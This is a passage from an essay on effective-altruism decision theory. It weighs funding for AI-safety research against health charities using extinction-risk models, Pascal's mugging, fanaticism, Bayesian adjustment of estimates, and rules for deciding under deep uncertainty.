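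A reader of Thorstad's 2022 post also objected to assuming a constant risk. If a sports team that experts expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than they thought, not just lucky. Likewise, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was probably low for most of them and will probably be low in the 80th. Someone unsure of the risk should therefore expect a longer future than someone certain it will always be 20%.

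But as another reader noticed, it is easy to get this calculation wrong by combining the danger of one possible world with the long future of another. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, including this one, and is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The average risk this century is about 10%, and the average future for survivors is about 5,000 centuries. Multiplying these averages makes removing a tenth of this century's risk seem to be worth 1% of 5,000, or 50 centuries. Yet by Thorstad's result it is worth a tenth of a century in either case, and so a tenth of a century on average. Giving some probability to a long future helps the argument only if that probability is for a world that is dangerous now and safe later, and in which grants can make a difference in between.

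It is hard to say how large that credence should be. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will, or won't, survive for a billion years. But ignorance doesn't justify a middling probability here, just as it didn't for the Yellowstone volcano. A typical species lasts one to ten million years, although no other species could defend itself with technology. A credence of one in a million is also hard to defend, because it requires near certainty about what advanced AI can't do. Even a defensible credence may be small, and donors disagree about whether a small probability should decide where their money goes.

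The future could also be very valuable without being long. Suppose that from the next century onwards there are a thousand times as many people, or digital minds whose lives count equally, and the risk stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 80 times the value of the present century. Thorstad's models assume slower growth, and he doubts that such rapid growth is likely. An advocate who relies on it has to expect AI or some other technology to transform the world very soon.

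### Which lives count

Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, and that it has this value whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject the second assumption. They think a couple who decide not to have a child do nothing wrong, even if the child would have been happy, because nobody misses out. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the lives that never begin are not a further loss.

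This view is difficult to hold consistently. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to suffer horribly and then die. If the misery in that life is a reason not to create it, it seems odd that the happiness in a good life is no reason to create it. But someone who accepts that happiness is a reason may have to say that a vast number of barely happy people would be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and donors have to decide what to fund before the question is settled.

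Extinction would also end every culture and leave everyone's projects unfinished, which might matter even if creating happy people does not. These losses make extinction worse than the sum of the deaths, but they don't become a million times worse if the future could hold a million times as many people.

Even if future lives count, the case for preventing extinction depends on their being good overall. A future with far more factory farming, or one under a permanent dictatorship, might contain more suffering than happiness, and preventing extinction would then do harm. An AI catastrophe also differs from an asteroid impact because the AI systems might survive it. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include them. If their lives were worth living, some future value would survive, but they might not have any experiences or care about anything worthwhile.

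Someone could accept that future lives count but give them less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years at today's population would count for about as much as the next 100 years would without discounting. Economists use discount rates partly because future benefits may never arrive, but Thorstad's models already include the chance of extinction. Discounting further means treating later people as less important just because they live later, which many philosophers find hard to justify. At 1% a year, one death today would count for more than 400 million deaths 2,000 years from now.

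### What survives without the argument

If the argument from the size of the future fails, donors can no longer say that reducing existential risk beats other causes no matter how little risk their money removes. They also lose the main reason for treating extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Counting only deaths, a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be about half as bad as extinction, so a donor who thought such a war much more likely than an AI catastrophe might reasonably fund efforts to prevent nuclear war instead.

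The case based on people alive today would survive, because it doesn't depend on anyone born later. In the previous section's optimistic calculation, AI safety work saved living people for about $120 each. A donor who believes that figure can justify funding the work without counting 10¹⁶ future lives, while a donor who believes the pessimistic figure of $1 million each needs to count something like that many. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of the living alone. He also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes.

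## Small probabilities of enormous outcomes

A donor who needs 10¹⁶ future lives to justify a grant is paying for a very small chance of an enormous benefit. Critics say this repeats Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal’s Wager* compares the wager to buying a lottery ticket, which can be worthwhile despite a low chance of winning if the prize is large enough. If the prize is infinite, the ticket has infinite expected value however small the chance of winning.

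Narayanan and Kapoor make the comparison in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that if extinction is almost infinitely bad because it prevents every future life, existential risk should always be everyone's top priority. They think this idea strongly influences people in AI safety.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem arises even when the payoffs are finite. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The wallet contains ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal can then expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and he hands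 over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. If the victim becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

One reply is that larger promises deserve more doubt. Pascal reasons this way about money. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000. If the probability always falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger can't persuade Pascal by promising more, but it is hard to be sure that it does. Another reply is that some other stranger might reward Pascal just as generously for keeping his wallet.

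*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. A mugger in a pub asks a stranger for a pint, on the grounds that an everyday action has a minuscule chance of affecting the fate of humanity. If there are 10¹⁶ lives to come, even a one in 10¹⁵ chance that buying the pint saves them is worth ten lives. But buying it might be just as likely to doom them, so the stranger has no clear reason to pay. Someone who funds AI safety needs a better reason than the mugger's to think the money is more likely to help than to harm.

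### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Advocates usually reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Many people put it at 1% or more, and the median among the forecasting tournament's AI experts was 3%. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as a mugger with magical powers. But Pascal cares about the chance that handing over his wallet will make a difference, and the equivalent for a donor is the chance that a particular gift will prevent a catastrophe.

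The table gives that chance under the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions used earlier to compare AI safety with health charities. It also assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the gift. The last column shows the chance at which the gift would save as many living people, on average, as the same amount given to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000.

| Gift | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Needed to match the charity |
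|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 41,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
| $5,000 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 8.2 billion |

Someone who gives $5,000 to AI safety will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe, even on the optimistic assumptions, whereas the same gift to a health charity would probably save a child. The critics are right about that, and pointing to a 3% risk of catastrophe doesn't answer them. But even on the pessimistic assumptions, the chance that the gift prevents a catastrophe is about 6,000 times higher than the chance Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise.

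### Voting, vaccines and smoke detectors

People often contribute to efforts even when their own contribution is unlikely to change the outcome. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would do $100 worth of good for each of 300 million citizens. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country on average, although it will almost certainly not change the result.

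Vaccination is similar. If most children in a town have had the measles vaccine, vaccinating one more will rarely prevent an outbreak. The analogy is looser, because the vaccine also protects the child who gets it.

Safety engineers also pay for equipment that will probably never be needed. Suppose airlines fit a $10,000 smoke detector to each of 20,000 aircraft, and each detector has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a crash that would kill 200 people. The detectors cost $200 million and prevent about ten crashes, saving about 2,000 lives at $100,000 each. An airline would be wrong to refuse to buy a detector because it would probably never be needed.

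These examples show that a small individual chance isn't enough reason to refuse. But in each of them, people have good reason to think the whole effort works. Votes decide elections, health officials can compare outbreaks in towns with high and low vaccination rates, and engineers can test detectors with real smoke. The 20,000 detectors also get many separate chances to be useful, so they will almost certainly prevent some crashes.

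AI safety grants all concern a single outcome. If a thousand grants together lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, the whole effort has a 99% chance of making no difference, either because humanity would have been safe anyway or because the catastrophe happens despite the grants. But a 1% chance of preventing a disaster isn't Pascalian, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

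Doubts about whether the field's work is effective lower the figure, though not necessarily by much. A donor who is 90% sure that the thousand grants achieve nothing, but thinks they might otherwise lower the risk by one percentage point, should put the chance that they prevent a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. That chance would fall to 1 in 10 million only if the donor were 99.999% sure that the grants achieve nothing, and few critics claim that much confidence. It is easier to doubt that the grants do more good than harm, and a donor who thinks good and harm equally likely can decline to fund them without any theory of how to treat tiny probabilities.

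Greaves and MacAskill make a similar comparison with seatbelts and helmets. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing them isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. People wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk of dying, which is much larger than the risk on any one trip. This objection is strongest against a sacrifice that isn't part of a larger effort. A grant to a field that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction is more like wearing a seatbelt.

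### What fanaticism commits a donor to

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, that probability of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Someone can fund AI safety on a 1 in 1,000 chance, or even 1 in 8 million, without accepting this, if they think chances of that size count. But a donor who would keep giving if the chance fell to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, provided the future might be large enough, does have to accept fanaticism.

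Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can spend $2,000 on malaria nets and save one life for certain, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him, but he thinks we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

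He also has an argument, from Nick Beckstead, that doesn't depend on maximising expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and the devil offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

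Each swap seemed reasonable, but the result seems crazy. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness is their name for almost the same view as Wilkinson's fanaticism. A reckless person accepts all the swaps.
- Timidity means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

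Timidity has strange consequences, although it looks like the most sensible of these. The simplest version puts an upper limit on how good things can be. If wonderful things happened long ago in other galaxies, the universe may already be close to that limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that events in ancient Egypt could change which of two charities a donor should support today. Russell (2021) examines such arguments in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and philosophers still disagree about how much they prove.

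Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Either they may have to change their ranking of two gambles when every prize in both is doubled, or, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, they must judge the higher chance of a trivial benefit to be at least as good as the lower chance of an astronomical one.

Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, is better than any finite good. A reckless donor would therefore have to take Pascal's wager seriously, and might neglect both malaria and AI in favor of whatever seemed most likely to bring infinite happiness.

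These results weaken two common arguments, though they don't settle which theory a donor should accept. Critics can't reject fanaticism just by calling it absurd, since the alternatives also have absurd consequences, and advocates can't treat expected value as obviously correct when the probabilities are minute. Tarsney (2023) modelled how hard it is to predict effects on the far future, and found that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". Anyone who does mind would need a case based on larger probabilities.

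### Ignoring the smallest chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that maximising expected utility can make a person very likely to end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". He says we each live only once and don't make enough decisions for a rare win to make up for our losses on long shots.

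Wilkinson replies that countless people's choices affect how well the world goes, so if enough people take even very unlikely gambles, some will succeed. But this holds only if the gambles succeed or fail independently. AI safety grants mostly don't, because they all depend on whether humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, which will happen only once.

Any exact threshold for ignoring small probabilities seems arbitrary. A threshold of one in a quadrillion would rule out Bostrom's mugger but none of the gifts in the table. Raising it to one in a million would rule out all the pessimistic gifts, but would also imply that voting isn't worthwhile for most people.

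The rule also depends on how we describe the outcomes, and Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, thinks it can't avoid this problem. For example, we could divide a 3% risk of extinction from AI into a million detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 3 in 100 million. Someone who ignored everything below one in a million would ignore each scenario, and so the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which we rank the outcomes from worst to best and disregard only the extreme ends, except to break ties. With the same threshold, a 3% risk of extinction is much too likely to disregard, however finely we divide it.

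But this version gives no reason to refuse an AI safety grant. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million, from 3% to 2.99995%. The probability of extinction is far above the threshold with or without the grant, so the reduction still counts. To dismiss the grant, a donor has to apply the threshold to the chance that the grant itself makes a difference.

Suppose a thousand donors each consider making such a $10 million grant and ignore any chance below 1 in a million. Every donor refuses, because 1 in 2 million is below the threshold. But if the effects add up, the thousand grants together would lower the risk by 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the threshold. They would save 4.1 million living people on average, about twice as many as health charities could save with the same $10 billion. A single foundation with $10 billion and the same threshold would therefore approve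 the whole programme, even though the donors reject every grant in it.

The donors could avoid this by applying the threshold to the programme as a whole. The size of each gift would then no longer matter, and they would again have to ask whether the field reduces the risk. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat the case for longtermism.

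But grouping can also justify paying the mugger. If everyone on Earth met two muggers, and each mugger had an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be above one in a million. The natural reply is that these chances aren't independent, because if magic doesn't exist, all the muggers are lying. AI safety grants may also share a flaw, such as a mistaken idea of what dangerous AI will be like. The donors should therefore estimate the effect of the whole programme directly, instead of adding up hopeful estimates for a thousand grants.

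### Karnofsky's adjustment

A donor can also doubt the estimate itself. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that when a rough calculation makes a charity look extraordinarily good, the most likely explanation may be an error in the calculation. A donor who picks the highest of a hundred rough estimates will probably pick one that is much too high.

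The remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what the donor believed about such projects before seeing the calculation. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

The prior has average m and standard deviation s, a measure of spread. The new estimate is x, and its error has standard deviation e. The result is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so a very uncertain estimate gets little weight.

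Suppose a donor thinks that projects save 100 lives per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Health charities save 200. The optimistic calculation for AI safety gives about 8,200, and the donor takes the standard deviation of its error to be half of that, or 4,100. The donor's prior of 100 lives gets almost 1,700 times as much weight as the calculation, so the adjusted estimate for AI safety is only 105 lives, and the donor gives to the health charity.

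This also protects the donor from muggers. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, larger claims eventually have less influence than smaller ones. But this protection depends on a very strong assumption. A project that saves 8,200 lives per $1 million is 81 standard deviations above average on this bell curve, so before looking at any evidence, the donor was virtually certain that no such project existed.

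A prior with a fatter tail makes exceptional projects rare instead of practically impossible. Suppose half of all projects save fewer than seven lives per $1 million, and about two-thirds save between 0.7 and 70. The average is still about 100 because a few projects do extremely well, and about one in 900 saves more than 8,200. If the calculation is also typically wrong by a factor of ten, we can apply the same formula to the logarithms of the numbers and then convert the result back into an average number of lives.

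| Claimed lives saved per $1 million | Adjusted, bell-curve prior | Adjusted, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 140 |
| 8,200 | 105 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

With the fat-tailed prior, the donor still cuts the optimistic estimate to about a ninth, but AI safety now looks more than four times as good as the health charity. The same adjustment raises the pessimistic estimate from one life per $1 million to about ten, still well short of the health charity's 200.

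The last row shows the drawback of the fat-tailed prior. Someone who uses it will be swayed by a mugger who promises enough, unless they assume that more extreme claims contain larger errors. That assumption seems reasonable for a man who claims magical powers, but it is harder to know how far it applies to a careful researcher's rough estimate.

Even with the fat-tailed prior, the result depends on how wrong such calculations usually are. The old claim that a $10 net saves a life was too optimistic by a factor of 550. If errors of that size are typical, the adjusted figure for AI safety falls from 900 lives to about 170, slightly below the health charity's 200. If better evidence about what grants achieve reduced the typical error to a factor of three while the estimate stayed at 8,200, the adjusted figure would be about 3,600.

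## Rules for deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Karnofsky's adjustment needs numbers that many critics think nobody has for AI safety. Analysts call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results.

Deep uncertainty differs from a small risk. Someone who buys one of ten million lottery tickets has a tiny but known chance of winning. If the organisers have lost count of the tickets and may have forgotten to put the winning one on sale, the chance could be high, tiny or zero. Deep uncertainty, which is a problem even when the true odds are good, is therefore separate from fanaticism, which is a problem even when the odds are known.

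Uncertainty also has levels, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?*. Sometimes people can assign a probability to each outcome, and sometimes they can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. At the deepest levels, they can't even make a reliable list. Work on AI risk seems to involve one of the deeper levels. Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that regulatory proposals increasingly require assessments of AI's risks to society, but rigorous quantitative methods for making them don't yet exist.

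The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, says people should still use expected value, with their best guess at the probabilities. The main worry about this advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well.

### Four rules and one decision

Suppose a donor has $1 billion and must give all of it either to health charities, which will save 200,000 lives, or to AI safety. The donor has three models of what AI safety grants achieve. In the first, which uses the earlier optimistic calculation, the money saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. In the second, which uses the pessimistic one, it saves 1,000. In the third, it raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which causes 82,000 deaths in expectation. The money could do this by speeding up AI, as the OpenAI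 grant may have done, or by paying for campaigns that go wrong. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, Thorstad said that lobbying about existential risk has provoked a backlash against all AI regulation.

| Lives saved | Health charities | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model | 200,000 | 8,200,000 |
| Pessimistic model | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Backfire model | 200,000 | −82,000 |
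| Worst result | 200,000 | −82,000 |
| Largest regret | 8,000,000 | 282,000 |
| Models in which it saves at least 100,000 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A donor who maximises expected value must assign a probability to each model. If the only candidates are the optimistic and pessimistic models, AI safety has the higher expected value as long as the optimistic one has a probability above about 2.4%. If the backfire model replaces the pessimistic one, the threshold rises only to 3.4%.

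Under maximin, the donor chooses the option whose worst result is best. This requires no probabilities, and it leads the donor to choose the health charities. The choice would be the same even if, under the optimistic model, funding AI risk reduction would save everyone on Earth.

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved under the same model. If the optimistic model is true, a donor who funds health saves eight million fewer people than one who funds AI safety. Funding AI safety has a regret of at most 282,000 lives, so this rule picks AI safety.

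Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?*. The donor decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. A donor satisfied with saving 100,000 lives would fund the health charities, but one who wants to save a million would fund AI safety, because the health charities can't save that many under any model.

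The rules give different results because each ignores something different. Maximin ignores the 8.2 million lives. Minimax regret is so sensitive to them that a mugger could exploit it by promising a large enough benefit and adding a model in which the promise is kept. The mugger would win the donor's money because the rule has no probability to discount the promise. Robust satisficing counts models, so splitting one model into several could change the result.

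All three rules that don't use probabilities therefore depend on who draws up the list. A donor who leaves out the mugger's model because it is too far-fetched is still making a judgement about probability.

### The donor's difference and the state of the world

The table shows the difference the donor makes. Someone who cares about how the world turns out might compare total losses instead, and maximin can then give the opposite answer.

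The optimistic model assumes a 10% risk of extinction, which means 820 million expected deaths. The pessimistic model assumes 1%, or 82 million. Suppose the backfire model assumes 3%, or 246 million. The optimistic model is optimistic only about what grants achieve, and its expected death toll is the highest of the three, so it is the worst case for either grant. Under it, the expected loss is 819.8 million lives after the health grant and 811.8 million after the AI safety grant, so maximin now picks AI safety.

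Maximin supports AI grants only because the most dangerous model is also the one in which those grants help. If the backfire model had a 20% risk, it would be the worst case, and maximin would support the health charities instead. If the donor compares single outcomes instead of averages, maximin can't rank the grants, because everyone might die whichever one the donor makes.

People often use "risk aversion" for both the wish to avoid the worst states of the world and the wish to avoid achieving nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates the two and treats dislike of unknown probabilities as a third attitude. It models the wish to avoid the worst with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people may reasonably give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

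One way to model risk aversion about how the world turns out is to square the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given level. In the optimistic model, humanity has a 90% chance of survival and the AI safety grant raises it to 90.1%. Squaring turns these into weights of 81% and about 81.18%. The grant is then worth about 0.18% of 8.2 billion lives, or about 14.8 million, compared with 8.2 million without squaring, so this kind of risk aversion makes AI safety look better.

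A donor can also apply the same formula to the difference their own gift makes. The grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people, and squaring that chance gives a weight of one in a million. The grant is then worth only 8,200 lives, far fewer than the 200,000 that the health charities will save. So two equally risk-averse donors can disagree about where to give, because one applies the formula to the state of the world and the other to the difference their gift makes.

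Aversion to unknown probabilities usually favours health charities if donors apply it to what their own gift achieves, because trials have measured the effects of bed nets. A donor who dislikes both disasters and unknown probabilities could favour either health charities or work on AI risk, depending on which dislike is stronger. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that donors, like anyone else whose choices affect others' welfare, should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

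In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue more narrowly against risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself. They think benevolence means wanting the world to be better, and that a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference can prefer a prospect that is worse for the world.

Here is a version of one of their examples. Without treatment, ten people in a village will survive an illness if a coin lands heads, and nobody will if it lands tails. One treatment saves ten more people either way, so 20 survive on heads and ten on tails. Another saves nobody extra on heads but 21 people on tails, so ten survive on heads and 21 on tails. The second treatment is better for the village, because the chance of ten survivors is the same and otherwise 21 survive instead of 20. But a donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose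 the first.

Donors who avoid unknown probabilities can also save fewer lives as a group. Suppose one urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. Two donors each choose an urn, and one ball is drawn from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from their chosen urn is black, and the second wins if theirs is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one. A cautious donor who thinks the chance of winning with the unknown urn could be as low as 40% expects it to save only 4.4 lives in the worst case, so they choose the known urn, which saves five on average. If both donors reason this way, exactly one wins and ten people live. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and 11 people would have lived.

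The urns are a poor analogy for AI safety grants. With the urns, one donor always wins when the other loses, whereas AI safety grants mostly succeed or fail together. The village example doesn't need a second donor, so it is still a problem for critics who reject AI safety only because a gift will almost certainly achieve nothing. These critics have to explain why certainty about their own contribution matters when they want to help other people. Greaves and colleagues suggest that it may matter to a donor who wants a more meaningful life, which is a different aim from benevolence.

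### A range of probabilities

Most donors know more than the three-model table assumes. They may be confident that the optimistic model's probability is below 50% without being able to give an exact figure. Philosophers represent this state of mind with imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probability functions that each assign an exact probability to every possibility.

Suppose members of the donor's committee put the probability of the optimistic model anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and give the rest to the pessimistic one. The expected number of lives saved by the AI safety grant then ranges from about 9,200 to 1.64 million. Members who put the probability above 2.4% favour AI safety, and the others favour health.

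A donor who applies maximin to these expected values chooses health, because AI safety's lowest figure, 9,200, is less than health's 200,000. A donor who takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures chooses AI safety if the highest gets more than about 12% of the weight. Maximality, a more permissive rule, rejects an option only if the same alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set, so here it allows either grant.

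Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the complaint that such rules give too much weight to a few of the probabilities in the range. The first two rules consider only the most extreme probabilities, and maximality can permit an option because of a single probability, even when all the others favour an alternative. Counting how many probabilities support each option seems better, but a range contains infinitely many, so the donor has to decide how to count them.

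If equal stretches of the range get equal weight, about 88% of the committee favours AI safety. That share falls to about 40% if each tenfold increase gets equal weight, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the one from 1% to 10%. Neither method is obviously right, and the choice between them determines which side has the majority.

A deeper objection goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. By giving every member a weight and treating the weights as probabilities, the donor can average the members' opinions into a single probability. Giving equal weight to equal stretches of the range produces about 10%, so the donor could simply have maximised expected value.

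A possible reply from Mogensen and Thorstad is that the whole range may be the right response to vague evidence, rather than a set of rival guesses at one correct probability. If so, the weights on its members aren't probabilities, and there is no reason to average them. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this fits badly with how many analysts talk, since someone who says a probability is unknown seems to assume that there is a correct one to find.

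### Robust decision making

Policy analysts have had to work without knowing the probabilities. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes a method that uses computers to test strategies against many possible futures instead of trying to predict the right one. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method around 2000. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study by David Robalino and Lempert of ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

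1. The analysts built a simulation in which people with different preferences decide how to use energy, and their decisions affect the economy.
2. They chose three policies to compare, which were a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain number, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth.
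4. Because there were too many combinations to test, they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the rest.
5. They identified the five numbers that mattered most, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future.
6. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well.

The last step in an analysis like this is to search the full range of futures for cases that would overturn the conclusion. If the analysts find any, they can design a new policy and start again.

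Robalino and Lempert found that the tax and subsidies together could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology offered increasing returns as its use expanded or people could learn about it by adopting it. They also compared the two policies across different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that broke the textbook assumptions, and found that the combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high.

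The 2.4% threshold is a very simple version of this map. A critic and an advocate who disagree about the probability of the optimistic model can still agree on the threshold, and then argue about whether the probability is above or below it.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the full method for AI. The series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* proposes it for AI governance. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophes have multiplied, but its author hadn't seen any computer modelling of this kind. Some policy advice has a similar aim. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States try to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. *Governing frontier general-purpose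 AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on a single forecast and should keep revising their controls.

An AI version of the simulation would be much harder to build. Economists have decades of data on how people respond to energy prices, but nobody has data on how a superintelligent system responds to attempts to contain it. Running more simulations won't help if they all leave out the same mechanism. Analysts also can't easily avoid estimating probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs", and a donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety is making such a trade-off.

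### What counts as good enough

Analysts who use this method often recommend a strategy that does reasonably well in most futures over one that does best in the largest number of them. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this preference by comparing it with voting.

Suppose each member of the donor's committee votes only for its favourite option, and the donor counts tenfold increases equally, so that health beats AI safety by 60% to 40%. If the donor then splits the health option into nets and vaccines, and half of the members who favour health prefer nets and half prefer vaccines, each gets 30%. AI safety now wins with 40%, although no member has changed its view of AI safety.

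Approval voting avoids this, because members can vote for every option they find good enough. If saving 100,000 lives is good enough and nets and vaccines each save about 200,000, every member approves of both. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters a great deal for policy, where people can divide an option into as many versions as they like.

The defence works only if the standard stays fixed when the options change. Analysts usually define a good enough strategy as one with low regret, which depends on the best alternative available. Mogensen and Thorstad would instead use an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we learned it was already too late to prevent.

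The choice of standard can decide the result. In the three-model table, the health charities win if the standard is saving 100,000 lives. If the standard is coming within 300,000 lives of the best option, AI safety passes under all three models and the health charities under only two. A standard can also apply to the state of the world, such as a risk of extinction below 5%. A health grant does nothing to meet that standard, and an AI safety grant that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% doesn't meet it either.

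Robust satisficing therefore supports the critic if the donor wants to be reasonably sure of doing a substantial amount of good, but it doesn't show that the donor should want that. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion about the rule, partly because other voting methods that need no threshold might be even better.

### Cluelessness

In all these comparisons the health grant saves 200,000 lives under every model, but that figure counts only its immediate effects. The children it saves will grow up, work, vote and have children of their own, and over several centuries the consequences could be far larger than the original benefit. Philosophers call our inability to predict the overall effect "cluelessness".

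Greaves has argued that some of this ignorance is harmless. A driver who stops for a pedestrian may change which children people conceive that evening, and so cause the birth of a future dictator, but the delay is just as likely to prevent one. The driver has no reason to expect one outcome more than the other, and so can ignore both. Saving children's lives is a harder case, because there are reasons on each side. A larger population might produce more scientists or put more pressure on the climate, and parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. These effects don't obviously cancel out, and nobody knows how to add them up.

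Greaves and colleagues note that the far-future effects of health programmes are at least as ambiguous as those of work on existential risk, and plausibly more so, which weakens the claim that uncertainty is a special problem for AI safety. Suppose the unpredictable effects of the health grant could range from ten million lives lost to ten million gained. Its worst result would then be a loss of 9.8 million lives, so it would no longer be a safe choice.

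AI safety also has unpredictable effects. If their range is the same as for the health grant, the worst result of funding AI safety is a loss of almost 10.1 million lives, and maximin still favors health by the same 282,000. If their range is narrower, maximin may favor AI safety. To apply the rule, the donor would have to know which grant has the wider range of unknown effects, but a clueless donor doesn't know this.

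Under maximality, a donor who takes the far future into account may be free to choose almost anything. Mogensen has argued elsewhere that the rule may not even oblige such a donor to prefer malaria nets to a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. If so, the donor may put health before AI safety, but critics can't say that the donor should, and advocates can't say that the donor should put AI safety first.

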